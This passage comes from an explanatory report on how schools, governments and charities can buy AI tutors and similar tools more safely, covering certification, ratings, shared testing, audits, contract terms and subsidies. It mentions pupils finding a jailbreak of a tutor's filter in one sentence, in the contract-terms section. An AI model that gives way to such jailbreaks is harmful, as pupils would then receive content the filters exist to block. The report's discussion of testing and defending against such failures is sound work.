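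The department also tells suppliers to back up their claims with robust evidence. Lucas (2026) reports in *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'* that a government-funded pilot found most firms' claims "impossible to substantiate". The pilot looked at educational benefits, not safety, but a vendor that can't support its main selling point may not have better evidence on rare harms.

In November 2026, the government proposed a certification scheme for education technology. The Department for Education would run it and might legally require companies to join if too few did so voluntarily (Lucas, *Ed tech certification scheme*, 2026). The scheme would cover AI tutoring tools, platforms for pupils with special needs and the systems that schools use to manage their records (Tes, *DfE sets out edtech safety standards*, 2026).

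A certificate would be much easier for a school to use than the standards themselves, but its value would depend on how the certifiers checked the product. Certifiers who only read documents could approve an AI homework tutor that has a good safeguarding policy but ignores a distressed pupil. They could catch that failure by posing as the pupil and checking whether an alert reached a member of staff. They would also have to repeat the test when the vendor changed the model.

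### Rules in the United States and the EU

US states have mostly left the choice of AI products to districts. Ohio, for example, required districts to adopt an AI policy by July 2026, but a policy on how staff and pupils use AI doesn't make a product safe.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes in its memo *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails* that states write a checklist for high-risk purchases, so that each district doesn't need its own experts. Districts would have to record a product's error rates, who tested it and whether the tester had a financial interest in the sale. They would also publish an assessment of its risks, with a two- or three-page summary for parents.

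These are proposals, and the memo gives no evidence that such checklists have led to safer purchases elsewhere. They also might not cover the homework tutor. The memo's high-risk category includes tools that affect discipline, grading or placement, monitor pupils' behaviour, or process very sensitive data. A tutor that only explains fractions may not seem to qualify, even though a lonely 14-year-old might confide in it. A state that adopts the idea should specify whether chatbots for children count as high-risk.

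The EU's AI Act treats some educational uses as high-risk, including systems that decide admissions, evaluate pupils' learning or watch for cheating in exams. Companies that provide these systems will have to manage risks, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. But an amendment postponed these duties to December 2027, and an AI tutor that doesn't assess pupils may not be covered.

Even a binding rule may achieve little if few organisations follow it. New York City requires annual bias audits of hiring algorithms, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) report in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* that fewer than 5% of covered employers published one. Those that did reported acceptable results, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out that a system can pass the law's overall test and still treat a particular group unfairly at one stage of hiring.

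### What does a rating or certificate cover?

Ratings supply information without forcing anyone to act on it. Three well-known schemes examine quite different things.

| Scheme | What it examines | Does it cover the build in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media's AI ratings | A non-profit's judgement of a product's risks to children and teenagers | Only if the product hasn't changed since the review |
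| 1EdTech's generative AI rubric | Suppliers' own answers about their data practices and use of AI | No, it describes the supplier's practices |
| MLCommons' AILuminate | A model's replies to prompts about 12 kinds of hazard | Only if the product uses the same model, precision and filters |

For a school, a Common Sense Media product review is probably the most relevant of the three, because it considers children and the whole product. AILuminate is more systematic, but a vendor could quote the full-precision model's grade while selling a tutor that runs on a 4-bit copy.

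A good grade also may not show a buyer which of two models is safer. A model gets AILuminate's top grade if fewer than 0.1% of its replies break the benchmark's rules. In the earlier example of 20,000 sensitive conversations, a rate of 0.1% would mean 20 failures. The cheaper model had eight and the safer one had two, so both would get the top grade if they did as well on AILuminate's prompts.

Like the security certificates described earlier, some AI certificates don't examine a model's behaviour. Galdon Clavell and Magaard explain that the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers only how an organisation manages AI. The UK Safer Internet Centre runs a narrower accreditation scheme, which assesses the filters that schools use to block harmful content. Powell stresses in *School Issued Devices Should Not Rely on Filtering Alone* that accreditation is "not a guarantee" and doesn't cover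 monitoring. An accredited filter could block a pupil's request for self-harm instructions without anyone at the school learning of it.

A buyer without technical training can check a certificate's limits by asking the vendor what the certifier tested, when, and in which version of the product. If the vendor can't identify the version, the certificate may still be evidence of good management, but a school shouldn't treat it as a safety result for the AI tutor its pupils will use.

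### Test once, then share the results

Testing costs each buyer far less when many buyers split the cost. The $43,600 comparison of two tutors described earlier was too expensive for one district. If 50 districts faced the same choice and split the cost evenly, each would pay $872.

The results of a shared test would apply only to districts using the same build and settings. Each district would still need to test the model with its own questions, especially if its pupils spoke languages the shared test left out.

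Buyers can also combine their purchasing power. In *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI*, Royall (2025) describes leading a San Antonio team that ran nearly 30 pilots of AI and other new technology. Many of the AI systems worked poorly in real city conditions. The team added responsible AI requirements to the city's purchases but found that one city lacked the leverage to change what vendors offered.

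Royall proposes cooperative purchasing, in which several governments buy through one competitively awarded contract. They would agree on tests and safety terms before inviting bids. This could avoid the weakness of piggybacking, because the contract would cover AI from the start. The GovAI Coalition, which created the AI FactSheet, has started drafting contract templates and looking for products its members could buy together. Royall calls these steps modest, and they don't yet show that cooperation produces safer AI. Independent laboratories test many other goods that cities buy, but Royall found no comparable system for AI.

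Governments can pool purchases on a much larger scale. Dyson (2026) reports in *DfE aims to secure schools 'fair' computer software deals* that ministers in England plan a £360 million scheme to reduce schools' software costs. Its stated purpose is to get schools a fair price, so it may not improve safety. If a scheme like this admitted only AI products that had passed an independent test, it could both lower prices and remove unsafe options.

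Pooling carries a risk because a faulty AI tutor chosen by a national buyer can reach thousands of schools, rather than just those in one district. A shared contract with two or three approved products would let schools switch when one of them fails.

### Should funders pay for local audits?

Charities in poorer countries often rely on donors for their AI systems. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that these donors should require an independent audit of each system they fund, with more scrutiny for systems that have more power over people. They want local experts to carry out the audits and contracts to guarantee their publication.

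Very little independent evaluation happens now. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. About a dozen institutions provide most of the estimated $350 million to $600 million a year in dedicated funding for AI in development, so a few decisions by these funders could affect many projects. As far as Galdon Clavell and Magaard know, none of them requires an independent evaluation as a condition of funding.

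Their best evidence that funding conditions can work comes from medicine. In 2005, journal editors began requiring researchers to register clinical trials before they could publish the results. Registrations on the main US website tripled within two years. In a separate comparison of large, publicly funded heart trials, the share reporting positive results fell from 57% to 8% after registration became mandatory. Other changes may have contributed, and registering a trial is much easier than auditing an AI system. But the example shows how an institution can change behaviour when it controls something people want.

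An audit may not help other buyers unless someone has promised to publish it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard's organisation, Eticas, audited a national child-welfare system that gave risk scores to 3.9 million children. The audit found that, in practice, the system detected poverty. Eticas delivered the report in March 2020, but it was never released, so other governments couldn't learn from it.

Eticas sells audits, which gives it a financial interest in this proposal. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe their past audits as inexpensive but don't give prices. They also want projects to pay for audits from their own budgets, which could be hard on a small charity. Suppose a charity runs an advice service on a $60,000 grant, and each conversation costs $3. Paying for a $15,000 audit from the grant would mean 5,000 fewer conversations out of 20,000. Funders could avoid this by adding the cost of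 the audit to the grant, or by paying for one audit of a product that several charities use.

### Five terms to put in a contract

A contract can address problems that a test before purchase can't, such as a later change of model. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) recommends that public buyers require a record of model versions, notice when a system's behaviour changes, a process for approving updates, and tests with real users before launch. The Federation of American Scientists also recommends audit rights, deadlines for reporting data breaches, and the buyer's right to take its data when it leaves.

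Neither source tested whether such terms make AI safer, but they suggest a short list of terms that would have helped in many of the cases described so far. The deadlines below are only examples.

| Subject | What the vendor could promise |
|---|---|
| Model and precision | To name every model and version in the product and, for open-weight models, the build and the bits used for the weights and the cache |
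| Changes | To give 30 days' notice before changing the model, precision, instructions or filters, along with new safety results |
| Incidents | To report serious harmful replies and data leaks within three days, including those that affected other customers |
| Exit | To let the buyer leave without a penalty after a serious incident or a change it rejects, and to return and then delete its data |
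| Liability | To pay for harm caused by negligence or an undisclosed change, and to carry insurance for it |

The term on changes needs an exception for urgent fixes. If pupils discover a jailbreak, the vendor should repair the filter that day and explain afterwards. The vendor may also depend on a host that doesn't disclose its own changes, and can then keep its promise only if the host makes a similar one. A charity that buys hosted access to an open-weight model could ask whether the host has tested the safety of its compressed cache, for example with the 35-minute check described earlier.

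The insurance requirement is especially important when the vendor is a young company like AllHere, because a bankrupt vendor can't pay. Paying monthly also limits losses. If an AI tutor that costs $70,000 a year disappears just after a payment, a district that pays monthly loses at most about $5,800, while one that paid for the year in advance could lose nearly all $70,000.

Buyers can get free help with writing these terms. The Southern Regional Education Board's *AI Procurement Questions*, a list for US schools and colleges, includes questions about whether contracts include exit strategies, whether vendors must help with the move to another product, and whether the buyer has counted the total cost of ownership. An administrator could answer these in an afternoon. Other questions on the list, such as how a district knows that its tools guarantee fairness, require the expertise that small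 buyers lack.

A school that wants 50 subscriptions probably can't persuade a large vendor to rewrite its contract. It can still compare vendors' standard terms and choose a vendor that names its model and gives notice of changes. Shared contract templates would help more, because a vendor has a stronger reason to accept the same terms from 200 schools than from one.

### When free access ends

A discount can make a safer product affordable. In the school district example, the safer model costs $12,000 a year and the cheaper one $2,000, so an 83% discount would remove the difference. But companies discount the products they want people to adopt, and those may not be the safest.

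When a discount ends matters as much as its size. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teachers in November 2025, it promised verified US school staff free access until June 2027. A school that starts in January 2027 would have six months of promised free access. If it then had to pay Copilot's education price, access for 50 staff would cost $10,800 a year. Before accepting any offer, a school should confirm the current end date and ask what the price will be afterwards.

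Charities that build services on free credits take a bigger risk. In May 2026, Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership that offers grants, credits for Anthropic's models and technical support to health, education and economic programmes in low- and middle-income countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard expect it to fund real services while open alternatives are weaker. They also warn that many projects will depend on one company's model and could face an uncertain future when the subsidies end.

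This isn't a good reason to refuse the credits if the alternative is no service. A refugee charity could accept them and still prepare to switch vendors by keeping its client records outside the vendor's system and saving its test questions to reuse on another model. It should also calculate what the service would cost without the credits. If it couldn't afford that, it should tell clients that the service may be temporary before they come to rely on it.

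### Can safety rules leave poor institutions with nothing?

Fixed requirements favour large vendors, which can spread the cost over more customers. If certification costs $50,000, a vendor with 2,000 schools pays $25 per school, while one with 20 schools pays $2,500. The smaller vendor might raise its prices or leave the market, even if its AI tutor is safer. Royall found that city procurement already favoured large vendors.

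Shared standards could also help small vendors compete. A small vendor that now answers different questions from 50 cities could pass one test and sell to all of them, which is why Royall expects cooperative purchasing to increase competition. Whether shared standards help or hurt small vendors overall depends on how much the test costs and who pays for it. A government could charge small vendors less or pay for their first test.

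Schools may also lack the money to comply. techUK (2025), a technology trade association, reported that 72% of school IT leads in England knew about the government's digital standards, but only 16% of schools said they met them in full. Those standards cover basics like broadband and cybersecurity, not the safety of AI products. The gap shows that schools can know about government standards without meeting them, but it doesn't prove that money was the obstacle.

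If a rule removes the only AI tutor a poor school can afford, its pupils may turn to consumer chatbots, as they may under a ban. The rule makes pupils safer only if the tutor did more harm than whatever they use instead.

Regulators can reduce this risk by matching requirements to the use. The Department for Education already does so to some extent. Its requirements on filtering, monitoring and children's emotional development apply to products for learners, while those on security and data protection also apply to tools that only teachers use. A cheap lesson planner therefore doesn't need every safeguard that a children's chatbot does. If a government sets a higher minimum for children's chatbots, it could use part of its software budget to help the poorest schools pay for one that meets it.
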